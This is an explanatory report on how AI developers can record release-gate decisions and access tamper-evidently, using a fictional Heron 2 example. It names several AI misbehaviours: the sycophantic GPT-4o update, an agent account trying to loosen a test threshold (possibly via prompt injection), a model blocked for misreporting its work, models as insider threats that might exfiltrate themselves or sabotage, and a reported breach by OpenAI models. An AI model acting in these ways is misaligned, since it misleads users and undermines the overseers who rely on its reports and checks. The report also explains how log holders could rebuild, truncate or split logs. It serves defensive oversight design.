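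If a repaired version later reaches the market, its Model Report has to compare test scores across versions, so the failing scores might appear there, but nothing explicitly requires the report to mention that the earlier version was blocked. All of this applies only to signatories, since developers may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes.

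### Whether a block needs as much detail as an approval

Ojewale and colleagues' scheme also lacks an event type for refusals, though it lets people approve, waive or attest. A developer could add one, since the core schema allows other event types. Without it, a blocked model appears in the log only as a model with no approval, just like one that nobody submitted. Catapang's gate returns the same kinds of information for a block as for a pass.

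There are decent arguments for requiring a less detailed record when a model is blocked. A blocked model reaches no new users, so the record has less potential harm to account for. If approving takes one form while blocking takes twenty pages, some reviewers will approve to avoid the work. A full account of how a model failed a test on biological weapons could itself be dangerous. A block also needs less justification, because one failure is enough to block a model, while approval requires the decider to be satisfied on every requirement. Catapang's gates, for example, block a model if any metric breaches its threshold.

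When a blocked model is retrained, whoever reviews the new version needs to know what the old one failed, by how much and on which version of the test. Otherwise they can't distinguish a real repair from a lucky second try. Detailed records of blocks are also necessary for finding out how well the gate works. Catapang defines two error rates for a gate: the probability that it blocks a safe candidate, and the probability that it passes a risky one. Nobody can estimate the first from a log that has no evidence attached to its blocks, and in such a log a gate that blocked models at random would look strict. A block on public release also doesn't make a model harmless, because staff may be using it while the public can't, as with Gemini 4 Argon.

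On balance, the record of a block should have the same fields as the record of an approval but can have much less prose. The hashes, test results and thresholds are easy to include because the gate has already produced them. The decider doesn't have to justify at length why every risk is acceptable. To keep blocking easy, a reviewer should be able to stop a release at once with a two-line entry and complete the record within, say, ten working days. Dangerous details can go in a separate file that only a few people are allowed to open, with the file's hash in the record.

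### Dissent and overridden advice

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a good test of the dissent field because the company published an unusually frank account of how it decided to release the update. It rolled the update out to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

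Before launch, automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls "vibe checks", and some of these testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time, and the review had no evaluation that measured it. OpenAI considered holding the update back based on the testers' impressions alone but decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

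Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, concluded that the biggest mistake appeared to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

A dissent field probably would not have prevented the launch, because the people who decided already knew about the testers' misgivings and had weighed them. The entry would have read something like "several testers find the tone slightly off", without the word "sycophancy", and would have been easy to dismiss next to good numbers.

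The dissent field would have been more useful afterwards, across many launches. The public knows about these misgivings only because the update went wrong. Other updates may have felt slightly off to some testers and caused no trouble, in which case the testers' unease would be weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. If every record had a dissent field, OpenAI could compare how often launches went wrong with and without recorded unease. Suppose that testers had recorded unease before 10 of 40 launches, and that 4 of those 10 went wrong, compared with 2 of the other 30. The failure rate would be 40% with unease and about 7% without it, so unease would deserve a lot of weight. If the rates were about the same, the company would have been right to rely on the numbers, even though it was unlucky this time.

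The record should state how many people were asked whether they objected and how many did, as in "9 asked, 2 objected". Otherwise, an empty field or "none" could mean either that nobody objected or that nobody was asked.

The GPT-4o case also shows why a record needs separate fields for dissent and overridden advice. Anyone involved in the review can dissent, but advice is overridden only when the decider departs from the recommendation of a person or body with a formal advisory role. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has that role for severe risks. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the vibe-checkers had such a role. OpenAI's blocking evaluations at the time mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and problems of personality and tone did not formally block a launch. A record of the April launch would have had an entry for dissent but probably none for overridden advice, so a log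 without a dissent field would have made the release look unopposed.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Under that policy, testers' opinions belong in the record's tests field rather than its dissent field, and they need a threshold for blocking a release. OpenAI's account does not give one. One way to set it is to decide in advance how many "no" answers will block the release, and to ask each tester, before they see any A/B results, whether they would release the model.

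People may hesitate to record objections under their own names, or may object to everything to protect themselves. The EU Code lists open challenge of risk decisions among the signs of a healthy risk culture, along with anonymous surveys that find staff comfortable raising concerns. A record can help by giving the dissenter's role ("one of six reviewers") and keeping the name elsewhere. It should also include the decider's answer to the objection, so that later readers can tell whether the decider considered it.

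### A worked example

Heron 2 is a fictional AI model that can carry out tasks on a customer's computer. One of the 14 tests at its release gate is an overrun test. The model gets 2,000 simulated tasks, each with a limit on what it may touch, and testers count the tasks in which it exceeds it. The developer's rule requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the overrun rate to be below 1.0%. This interval, calculated here with Wilson's formula, is roughly the range of true overrun rates that fit the count.

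The developer blocked one build of Heron 2 in March 2026. It then retrained the model, added a step to request the customer's permission before risky actions, and submitted a new build.

| Field | Record 41 | Record 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Heron 2, build 3; weights 7c1e09…, configuration 52ab44… | Heron 2, build 4; weights e03b71…, configuration 9d60f2… |
| Proposed scope | 400,000 paying accounts, for chat and computer tasks | The same 400,000 accounts and uses |
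| Tests | 13 of 14 passed. Overrun test 7.1, task set A: 31 overruns in 2,000 (1.55%), interval 1.09% to 2.19% | 14 of 14 passed. Overrun test 7.1, task set B: 9 overruns in 2,000 (0.45%), interval 0.24% to 0.85% |
| Threshold | Overrun rule 3.2, in force since January 12, 2026: upper end below 1.0% | Overrun rule 3.2, unchanged |
| Outcome | Block, March 9, 2026, 16:20 | Approve with conditions, April 7, 2026, 11:05 |
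| Decider | R. Osei, chief risk officer, under policy section 4.1 | R. Osei, under policy section 4.1 |
| Reasons | Upper end is more than twice the limit; 6 of the 31 overruns deleted files | Upper end is within the limit; 0 of the 9 overruns deleted files; weekly checks would reveal a higher rate in real use |
| Conditions and expiry | No release until a new build passes all 14 tests; no expiry date | Staff check 5,000 real tasks a week; more than 40 overruns (0.8%) ends computer tasks within 24 hours. Lapses after 90 days, on July 6, 2026 |
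| Dissent | 6 asked, 1 objected: release to 5% of accounts, since 25 of the 31 overruns did no damage. Answer: 6 deletions are too many | 6 asked, 1 objected: a second attempt should face a 99% interval, whose upper end is 1.03%. Answer: the weekly checks cover this |
| Overridden advice | None; the review committee advised a block, 5 to 1 | The committee advised expiry after 60 days; Osei chose 90, to have 12 full weeks of checks |
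| Previous decision | Record 38: approved for 900 staff, February 16, 2026 | Record 41: block; this is the second attempt |

A reader can recompute both intervals from the counts. The rule has the same version number in both records, so the developer did not loosen it between attempts. The second attempt used new tasks, so the model can't have passed by memorizing the old ones, although it could still have learned the style of the test. A reader can't tell from the records whether the simulated tasks resemble what customers do, which is partly why there are weekly checks of real tasks.

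The dissent in record 44 is serious, because a stricter standard for later attempts is one way to guard against lucky passes. Balachandran proves that a developer can limit the chance of ever issuing a false verdict across a series of updates by dividing a single error allowance among them. By that reasoning, Heron 2 should perhaps have faced a harder test in April, and it would have narrowly failed with a 99% interval.

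Osei's answer is also sound, and a reader can check it. If the true overrun rate in real use were 1.0%, a sample of 5,000 tasks would contain 50 overruns on average, and more than 40 about nine times in ten, so one week would probably be enough to end computer tasks. If the true rate were 0.45%, as in the test, the check would raise a false alarm less than one week in a thousand. Accepting up to a week of exposure is still a judgment, but the record shows who made it and what they knew.

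Build 4 met the requirement, so the condition in record 44 is not a waiver. If Osei had accepted the dissenter's proposal in March to release build 3 to 5% of accounts, that would have been a waiver, because build 3 had failed. Record 44 would fit Ojewale and colleagues' Approval event, with the weekly check as a constraint. Record 41 would need an event type they do not list.

Suppose the developer rewrites Heron 2's system prompt in June to make the model friendlier. The weights stay the same, but the configuration hash no longer matches the one in record 44, so the approval does not cover the new version. The developer has to open another entry, even though July 6 is still weeks away.

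## Records of who had access to the model, the test results and the gate itself

Record 44 for Heron 2 shows 9 overruns in 2,000 simulated tasks, which is few enough to pass. But a reader can't tell from the record whether 9 was the true count. Suppose the test found 29 overruns, and an engineer relabeled 20 of them as successes before the gate read the file. The developer would have approved a build that should have failed, and record 44 would look the same. Someone could also raise the limit in rule 3.2 without changing its version number, and later readers would think the looser limit had applied since January. Or someone could swap the model file after the decision. Comparing the hash in the record with the hash of the file that customers use would reveal the swap, but not who made it or when.

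An access record shows who used or changed something, or tried to and was refused. A developer needs such records for the model's weights, the test data and results, the gate's rules, and the log itself.

### Which events to record

The most detailed public guidance on access records is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of protective measures that the US standards agency wrote mainly for government systems. Each organization chooses which events to log but must explain why they would be enough to investigate an incident. A company could therefore follow the catalog without logging changes to a safety threshold. NIST is adapting the catalog to AI, which a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to call "super intelligence." Its page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists a planned version for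 AI developers, but the only outline there so far is for predictive AI.

A reasonable list for a release gate would be:

| Object | Use | Changes | Refusals and emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copying, downloading, loading onto a server | Retraining, replacing or deleting a file; giving or removing access | Failed logins, stopped copies, emergency access by on-call staff |
| Test data and results | Opening questions or answers, running a test, exporting results | Adding or dropping tasks, rescoring, correcting or deleting results | Attempts by training staff or training software to open test data |
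| Gate rules and override rights | Each use of a right to approve or override | New thresholds, new approvers, a check turned off | Rejected approvals, releases that bypass the gate |
| The log | Reading, searching, exporting | Moving or deleting entries, changing what gets logged | Refused readers, periods when logging failed |

Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories keep a registry of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. They also authorize each person and program with access, and check those authorizations at least every six months. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same goals. To be confident that it has found every copy of a model it withdraws, a developer needs both a registry of where the copies are now and a log of who made them and when.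 OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists multi-party approval and "detailed logging" among its protections for weights. It is less definite about access through software interfaces, where the granting of access "may be monitored and logged".

Recording who read the test data matters as much as recording who changed it. If the team that retrained Heron 2 had opened task set B before April, it could have trained build 4 on the same tasks that would be used to test it. The log should also include every test run, even abandoned ones, because rerunning a test and keeping the best result makes a lucky pass more likely, just as submitting several candidates does.

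Ojewale and colleagues recommend treating safety policies as versioned items, with each change tied to a person and a time. The same should apply to the list of people who may approve a release. Otherwise a manager could add their own name, approve a model and then remove the name without leaving a record.

Logs should include denied access attempts because repeated failures can be the first sign of an intruder or a colleague trying to get around the restrictions. Denials are also evidence that a control works, since a reader can't tell from a log of successes alone whether the system has ever denied anyone access.

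For emergencies, NIST allows for an "audited override", which lets people in named roles bypass the normal controls under conditions set beforehand, such as a threat to life. At a release gate, the emergency might be an attack on customers that only an untested update can stop. The override should then produce an access record of who bypassed the gate and a decision record of the waiver that let the update go out without its tests.

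Logging can fail, for example when storage fills up. NIST's catalog lists possible responses, including overwriting the oldest records and shutting the system down. Overwriting would be a poor choice here, because the oldest entries may be the only evidence about an earlier blocked release. It would be safer to keep the gate closed to new approvals until logging works again. Few releases are too urgent to wait a few hours, and a backup log can cover those that are.

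### What an entry contains

NIST requires six pieces of information in an audit entry. NIST says a minor revision in August 2025 left them unchanged. The example entry below records an attempt to change Heron 2's overrun rule on the evening before the developer approved build 4.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | Request to raise the limit in overrun rule 3.2 from 1.0% to 1.2% |
| When | April 6, 2026, 22:14:07 UTC |
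| Where | Gate rule server; the request came from build machine 17 |
| Source | Release-preparation program, session 8841 |
| Outcome | Refused: rule changes need two approvals, and this one had none |
| Identity | Agent account prep-2, acting for M. Tanaka, release engineer |
| Added: authorization | No. 318, "prepare build 4 for release", valid until April 8 |
| Added: related decision | Record 44, then open |

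The last two fields are additions, which NIST permits where an audit needs them. They connect the event to the decision it could have affected. From this entry, a reader of record 44 would know that a program tried to loosen the rule and failed, and whom to ask about it. The attempt may have an innocent explanation, such as a program that copied settings from another product.

The identity field can't show who acted if ten people share an account called "admin". NIST tells organizations to weigh this loss of accountability before they allow shared accounts, and suggests adding the individual user's identity to the log entry if they do. The time field is reliable only if the clocks on different systems agree. If the rule server's clock runs five minutes behind the gate server's, a reader may not be able to tell whether a change came before or after the verdict. NIST's catalog therefore includes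 a measure for combining records from different systems into one trail, with a stated tolerance for differences between clocks.

### Two people, separate jobs

In the example, the rule server rejected the change because nobody had approved it. NIST calls this kind of safeguard dual authorization, in which the system carries out a command only after two authorized people approve it. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. At a release gate, dual authorization is most needed for copying weights out of protected storage, loosening a threshold, overriding a block and deleting log entries.

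Stopping a model should take only one person. NIST warns that waiting for a second approval can be risky when safety calls for an immediate response. The developer can reverse a mistaken stop after some hours of lost service, but can't reverse a mistaken release of weights to the public.

Two approvers don't help much if both need the launch to happen. Separation of duties addresses this by dividing the work so that no one person can both commit an abuse and hide it. NIST's main example is that the staff who control access should not also run the audit system. At a release gate, the people who train the model should not score its tests, and the person who decides should not be able to edit the threshold or the log. In the Heron 2 example, R. Osei could approve build 4 but would need somebody else to change rule 3.2. The EU Code applies a similar idea to executives. Signatories can meet its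 requirement on responsibilities partly by giving risk monitoring to an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products.

A company of 15 people may not have enough staff to separate these duties. It could have an outside firm keep the log, which would separate the most important duty at modest cost. Even in a large company, a chief executive could order several people to cooperate in an abuse. Separating duties doesn't prevent that, but more people would know about the order, and each would leave entries in the log.

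### Logging the readers of the log

Each time someone reads the log, the same log should record it. NIST requires organizations to raise an alert when they detect unauthorized access to audit information, which is hard to do without recording who reads the log. Someone planning to alter a test result could read the log to learn which actions it records. The log also contains sensitive material, such as which models are awaiting a decision and who objected to the last one. Most readers should have read-only access, so that they can't delete evidence of their own actions.

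The main objection to recording who reads the log is that it could expose whistleblowers. If a newspaper reports a blocked release that the company hasn't announced, management can look up who opened the entry that week. The EU Code counts it as a sign of a healthy risk culture when a company doesn't retaliate against staff who take well-founded concerns about systemic risk to the authorities, but a manager with a list of readers could retaliate discreetly. As a partial remedy, somebody outside management, such as the board's safety committee, could hold the list and release it only for a stated investigation. The log would also record each request for the list.

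### Accounts used by AI agents

Many of the accounts in a developer's log will belong to AI agents, which act on a computer with little supervision. If an agent uses an employee's account, the log will attribute all its actions to the employee. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a NIST project to address this and related problems. They want access systems to distinguish agents from humans, link each agent to the user it acts for, and log its actions under its own identity. They also want to track the prompts and data an agent receives.

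Their paper consists mostly of questions about how to make an agent's log of its actions and intentions tamper-proof, how to tie an action back to a human's authorization, and whether an agent's identity should last or expire with its task. The responsible NIST center's project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments received but still describes the project as one the center might undertake. Developers therefore have to choose their own rules for now.

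A workable rule is to give each agent its own account and have each log entry state the version of the model that runs the agent, the person or process that authorized it, what the authorization covers and when it ends. If one agent starts another, the new agent's entries should name the first, so a reader can follow the chain back to a person. If a scheduled program started the agent, the entry should name the program and the employee responsible for it.

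Tanaka had authorized prep-2 to prepare build 4 for release, which doesn't obviously include asking to loosen the limit in rule 3.2. The agent may have misunderstood the task, or it may have read a document containing hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A list of what the agent had read that evening would help an investigator decide between these explanations, and would be fairer to Tanaka than an entry with only a name.

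When an AI agent requests access, the system that receives the request should write the log entry, not the agent. OpenAI blocked GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users, so an agent's own account of its actions is not sufficient evidence. Agents also shouldn't count toward dual authorization, because two agents acting for the same person provide only that person's approval.

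The case is harder when the agent runs on the model under review. The EU Code treats models as possible insider threats that might copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. If build 4 could edit the file with its own test results, its approval would depend partly on its honesty. The access records should show that no agent running on build 4, or on a closely related build, could change the tests, the results or the rules.

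### Outside evaluators

Under Measure 7.3 of the EU Code, the Model Report must describe the access and other resources that the developer gave to its own evaluation teams and to outside evaluators, because "independent experts tested the model" can describe very different amounts of work. Outside evaluators may instead send their part directly to the AI Office when the developer submits its report, which is preferable if they and the developer might disagree about what the evaluators could see.

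According to an appendix to the Code, evaluators should, where appropriate, get the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, along with its written reasoning and internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). They also need information such as past test results, an adequate computing budget and enough time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days.

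Experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) suggest that recording only "full access" or "limited access" would leave out resources that can change an audit's result. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how far it could see into a model. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different question, access was decisive. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to a single internal layer accounted for most of the difference. The first two tasks used small models built for the study, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models.

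Goyal and colleagues also describe the only outside investigation of the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Readers need to know these limits to judge what the investigators could have missed.

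Logging evaluators too closely could undermine their tests. For instance, a developer could train the model to do well on the questions it had seen. The EU Code therefore forbids developers to store or analyze test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. An access record for an evaluator should include the account, the model version, the session times, the number of queries and the computing power used, but not the questions or answers. The evaluator can keep those and give the developer a hash of the file, in case of a later dispute. The same approach could work for the assessors embedded at OpenAI.

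### Downloads of restricted models

A developer can also restrict a model by approving each person who downloads it. Hugging Face, which runs a public hub for models and datasets, calls this "gating", though each decision covers one applicant rather than a whole class of users. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes how applicants share their contact details and accept the owner's terms. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, owners can accept or reject requests, revoke access later and download an access report. The hub sorts users into lists, including lists of accepted and rejected users.

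These lists are a good start, and an outsider could compare them with a decision record that limits a model to, say, 400 vetted laboratories. But they show only each user's current status, so an owner who wants a history should log every change separately. Revoking access doesn't delete copies a user already downloaded.

The reasons for refusals are the weakest part of these records. In *Gated Models*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a group that hosts medical models complained that the website had no field for a reason. Hugging Face's programming interface accepted a reason of up to 200 characters, but applicants didn't see it. This affects people such as hallowheart, a robotics researcher who was refused a Meta model and asked in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access* whether more information was needed. According to a reply in the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite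 attaining it through Llama.com*, Meta's employees decide where approval is manual, and Hugging Face does not normally intervene. The model's owner therefore has to record the reason for a refusal, and a short code such as "identity not confirmed" would often be enough.

### Volume, staff privacy and sensitive tests

Access records far outnumber decision records. If 2,000 servers each load a model's weights three times a day, they produce about 2.2 million entries a year, while the gate's rules might change 20 times. NIST notes that an organization may want the ability to log every file access but use it only in specific circumstances. A developer can log every event that involves the rules, the test results or the log itself, because these events are relatively few. Software can check each routine loading of weights against the registry, store hourly totals and write a full entry only when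 something doesn't match.

The loss of staff privacy is a more serious drawback. A log of who opened which file and when also shows who works at night and who has lost interest in a project. NIST advises limiting personal information in audit records to what a privacy assessment has found necessary. The developer can use staff codes in the log and have a separate team keep the list that matches codes to names. In a team of five, colleagues will guess whose code is whose, so the developer should also bar managers from using the log for performance reviews. Recording everything on an employee's screen is rarely justified. NIST treats it as a separate measure for defined situations, such as suspicion of a particular person, and tells organizations to consult lawyers first.

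Log entries can also reveal what a test contains. A file name or search term might show which step in making a pathogen the evaluators consider hardest. As with dangerous details in a decision record, the developer can keep the full entry in a restricted file and put only a neutral identifier, a redacted summary ("biology test 12, answer key opened") and the file's hash in the log.

A plain hash does not always hide the content it was computed from. The number of overruns in Heron 2's test can only be between 0 and 2,000, so anyone could hash all 2,001 possible values and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer should add a long random string to the content before hashing it and keep the string in the restricted file, so that only authorized readers can check the hash.

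## How a log can show that it has not been altered, and what it cannot show

The hashes in Heron 2's decision records let a later reader detect a swapped model file. The log needs similar protection, because the people with the strongest motive to change an old entry may work for the company that stores it. Cryptography can make such changes detectable, but it protects only what someone has recorded, starting when they record it.

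### Hash chains

SHA-256, the hash function used to identify model files, can also protect log entries, because nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Each entry's own hash covers both its content and that earlier hash, so it depends on everything since the start of the log.

A toy chain with two-digit hashes shows how this works. Each entry contains one number, the count of overruns that testers recorded in a safety test. An entry's hash is the last two digits of the result of adding its number to 7 times the previous hash. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash.

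| Entry | Overruns | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 00 | 0 × 7 + 31 = 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 29 | 31 | 31 × 7 + 29 = 246 | 46 |
| 3 | 12 | 46 | 46 × 7 + 12 = 334 | 34 |

An engineer now changes 29 to 9 in entry 2. The calculation becomes 31 × 7 + 9 = 226, so the hash of entry 2 should be 26. If the engineer keeps the old hash, 46, it no longer matches the content of entry 2. If the engineer changes it to 26, entry 3 still lists 46 as the previous hash, and a reader who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch there.

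With this toy rule, the engineer could write 129 instead of 9, because 129 also produces 46. SHA-256 makes that trick impractical.

### What the holder of the log can still do

An engineer who can edit the whole file can alter entry 2 and then change entry 3 to match. If they change the previous hash in entry 3 to 26 and the entry's own hash to 94 (26 × 7 + 12 = 194), the chain replays without error. With SHA-256, a laptop could rebuild a chain of a million short entries in seconds.

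Removing the latest entries is even easier. If the engineer deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and the log can continue from there. The latest entries may well be the ones somebody most wants to remove, such as yesterday's block on a model the company has promised customers for next week.

A bare hash chain cannot confirm that a log is complete and unaltered, although Ojewale and colleagues, whose core schema includes two hashes for this kind of chain, write that auditors can replay it to confirm that the trail "has not been altered or truncated since it was written". The verifier in their Python library starts from a fixed value, recomputes every hash, and returns a yes or no, the number of events checked, and the position of the first mismatch. It would catch a careless edit, or a deletion from the beginning or the middle. But if somebody deleted the last three events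 from a log of 500, it would report 497 valid events, and an auditor would have to know from another source that there had been 500. The verifier would also accept a log that had been fully rebuilt.

In their next sentence, they say more carefully that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log". Their architecture also includes optional signatures and optional anchoring to outside services. For release decisions, the anchoring should be compulsory, because without it the developer can rewrite the whole log.

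### Signatures

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If the log server signs every entry with a private key that engineers can't use, they can't rebuild the chain, because the new entries would lack valid signatures.

The company controls the server and its signing key, however, so management could have the whole log rebuilt and signed again. Signatures also don't stop anyone from deleting the latest entries, because the signatures on the remaining entries stay valid. Signatures become much more useful once somebody else has a copy. If a member of the review committee keeps a signed receipt for a record that later vanishes, the company will find it hard to deny that the record existed.

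Signatures may also weaken with age. Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to new cryptography faster, because AI companies had made discoveries that affect encryption now in use. US officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. But if a company keeps a log for ten years, someone may eventually be able to forge its signatures and produce a convincing entry dated 2026. *tlog checkpoint*, a specification for signed summaries of logs, already recommends a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Copies of the log's hashes held outside the company give further protection, because a forger in 2036 can't make a new entry match a hash that outsiders have held since 2026.

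### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a chain, a reader has to get the whole log and replay the chain. This is slow for a log with millions of access records, and the developer may not want to show an inspector every record to prove that one is genuine. A Merkle tree solves both problems by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, and so on until one hash remains. This hash, called the tree head, depends on every entry. The tree below has seven entries, with hashes e1 to e7.

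```
               head
             /      \
           k          l
         /   \       /  \
        g     h     i    e7
       / \   / \   / \
      e1 e2 e3 e4 e5 e6
```

To show that entry 4 is in the log, the developer provides the entry and the hashes e3, g and l. The reader hashes the entry to get e4, combines it with e3 to get h, combines h with g to get k, and combines k with l. If the result equals the tree head, the entry is in the log. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof, and they reveal nothing readable about the other six entries.

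The proof grows slowly because each step up the tree halves the number of hashes left. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. With 32-byte hashes, that is about 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log only added to an older one. Suppose a reader saved the tree head when the log had three entries. That head was the hash of g and e3. The developer now provides e3, e4, g and l. The reader recomputes the old head from g and e3, then uses all four values to compute h, then k, then the current head. If the results match the saved and current heads, the first three entries are the same in both versions. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

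A consistency proof would expose the deletion that the chain verifier missed, because a log missing its last three entries could not be consistent with its earlier head. This works only if the reader kept that head. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach designed their trees for an untrusted logger, with auditors who regularly challenge it to prove that old events are still present and that the log agrees with its past versions.

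### Certificate Transparency and outside witnesses

Certificate Transparency applies this idea to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates. If an authority issues a criminal a certificate for a bank's website, the criminal can impersonate the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs to which the authorities submit certificates. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the certificate within a fixed maximum delay. The bank, or a service acting for it, can read all new entries and look for certificates the bank never requested.

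The logs don't prevent bad certificates, and someone has to read the logs to detect them. Certificate authorities use the logs because they expect browsers to refuse certificates without proof of logging. A developer could create similar pressure by having its servers refuse to load any model without an inclusion proof for the model's approval. A cloud company that hosts the model could require the same proof, which would be better because the developer doesn't control the cloud company's servers.

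Unlike certificates, release decisions are often not public. In *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, Mih (2026) proposes a way to keep the entries private. The developer stores the log and sends only signed checkpoints to outsiders, called witnesses. Each checkpoint contains the tree head, the number of entries and the time. The witnesses check that each checkpoint extends the last one they accepted and then countersign it. Mih uses a variant of the Merkle tree that suits steadily growing logs. The proposal is one person's draft for an internet standard and may change.

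Mih lets developers choose whether to publish checkpoints but sets rules for those who do. They must declare the longest interval between checkpoints, so that a missing one is a warning sign. They must name their witnesses, and witnesses they run themselves don't count. They may not claim outside assurance for entries added since the last witnessed checkpoint, because they could still change those entries unnoticed.

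The interval between checkpoints limits how far an entry can be backdated. If the developer sends a checkpoint every hour and the witness takes five minutes to sign it, somebody could backdate an entry by up to 65 minutes. With one checkpoint a week, they could add a record of a deliberation that never happened several days after a release.

A witness can learn something even from a checkpoint, because a log of release decisions grows slowly. If it grew from 43 entries to 44 shortly before an expected launch, the witness would know that something had happened. Mih mentions that developers can hide this by padding the log with dummy entries. Putting the far more numerous access records in the same tree would also hide the decisions.

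### Two versions of one log

A developer could also show different logs to different readers, which is called a split view. Suppose a regulator sees a log in which record 41 is a decision to block Heron 2, while a large customer sees one in which record 41 is a decision to approve it with conditions. Both logs can have correct hashes, valid signatures and valid consistency proofs, so neither reader could tell from their own log that the other exists.

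If the regulator and the customer compare their tree heads, they will find two different heads for a log of the same size, both signed by the developer. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that signing each head makes this kind of misbehavior undeniable. But the two may not know about each other, and a customer may not be allowed to discuss the log with anyone.

Witnesses automate the comparison. If a witness has countersigned the head of the regulator's version, the developer can't give the witness a consistency proof from that head to the customer's version, so the witness doesn't countersign the customer's head. The customer accepts only countersigned heads and therefore knows that something is wrong.

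Sigsum (2022), a project that develops such logs, pointed out on its mailing list that a countersignature from one witness doesn't rule out a split view, and means only that nobody has shown that witness a conflicting version of the log. A witness's first countersignature shows even less, because the witness has no earlier version to compare with. Readers can instead require a quorum, a minimum number of countersignatures, as the witness-signature specification *tlog cosignature* describes.

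A larger quorum makes it harder for a developer to get two versions of the log accepted. With *n* witnesses and a quorum of *q*, the developer needs at least 2*q* − *n* witnesses to sign both versions. If there are five witnesses and readers require two signatures, the developer needs no dishonest witness, because it can show one version to two of them and the other version to another two. With a quorum of three it needs one dishonest witness, and with a quorum of four it needs three. However, with a quorum of four, two offline witnesses can hold up a release.

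A log's operator can also mislead a reader by presenting an old tree head. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes adding a log of this kind to a small service that publishes people's encryption keys. The first version of the monitoring tool didn't check how recent the tree head was, so the service could have hidden new entries by presenting an old head with valid signatures. Fixing this took 15 lines of code to check the time on the witnesses' signatures. An inspector of release decisions should also check that time, or a developer could hide this month's block by presenting last month's log.

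A developer would need several independent organizations prepared to act as witnesses for years and to speak up when a check fails. The software is not the main obstacle, since Valsorda added the whole log in fewer than 500 lines. Witnesses already exist, though some are still experimental. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes one that outside log operators can apply to use, but warns that it is a test service and likely to have bugs.

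A failed check may have an innocent cause. If a disk fails and the developer restores yesterday's backup, the log will be shorter than its last witnessed head. Mih proposes that witnesses treat every such failure as evidence that somebody changed the log, and never as an error to retry. This is strict but sensible, because a developer who had deleted a record could also claim to have restored a backup. The developer should keep a second copy of the log elsewhere, so that it can recover the missing entries and prove that they match the witnessed head.

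### Whether the release waits for the record

These protections apply only once the entry exists. If a system acts first and writes the record afterward, a crash in between leaves an action with no record. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that designers therefore have to decide whether the acknowledgment point, when the system signals its caller to go ahead, comes before or after the record is safely in storage.

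Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, checks individual requests to an AI system against a policy. For each decision, it writes a sequentially numbered record and returns a signed receipt. The receipt shows whether the operating system had already confirmed that the record was stored. If a write fails, the prototype stops so that no number is skipped. When it restarts, it discards a half-written final record but does not continue if a complete record is damaged or a number is missing. It can later group the records into Merkle trees with signed heads.

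Beshane measured the overhead on an Apple M4 Pro computer. The results below are medians from 20 runs of 1,000 requests each, with four requests in progress at a time and prompts of 2,048 bytes.

| What happens before the system answers | Median wait (ms) | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| It checks the policy and records nothing | 0.0009 | 1,717,597 |
| It also writes and signs a record, without waiting for storage | 0.14 | 27,193 |
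| It waits until the record's data are in storage | 16.0 | 240 |
| It waits until the data and the file's details are in storage | 16.0 | 244 |

The prototype was about 113 times slower when it waited for storage than when it didn't. Handling more requests in parallel didn't help, since the records have to enter the sequence one at a time. The trees took little time by comparison. The prototype built and signed a tree for 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, and checked an inclusion proof in about 4 microseconds.

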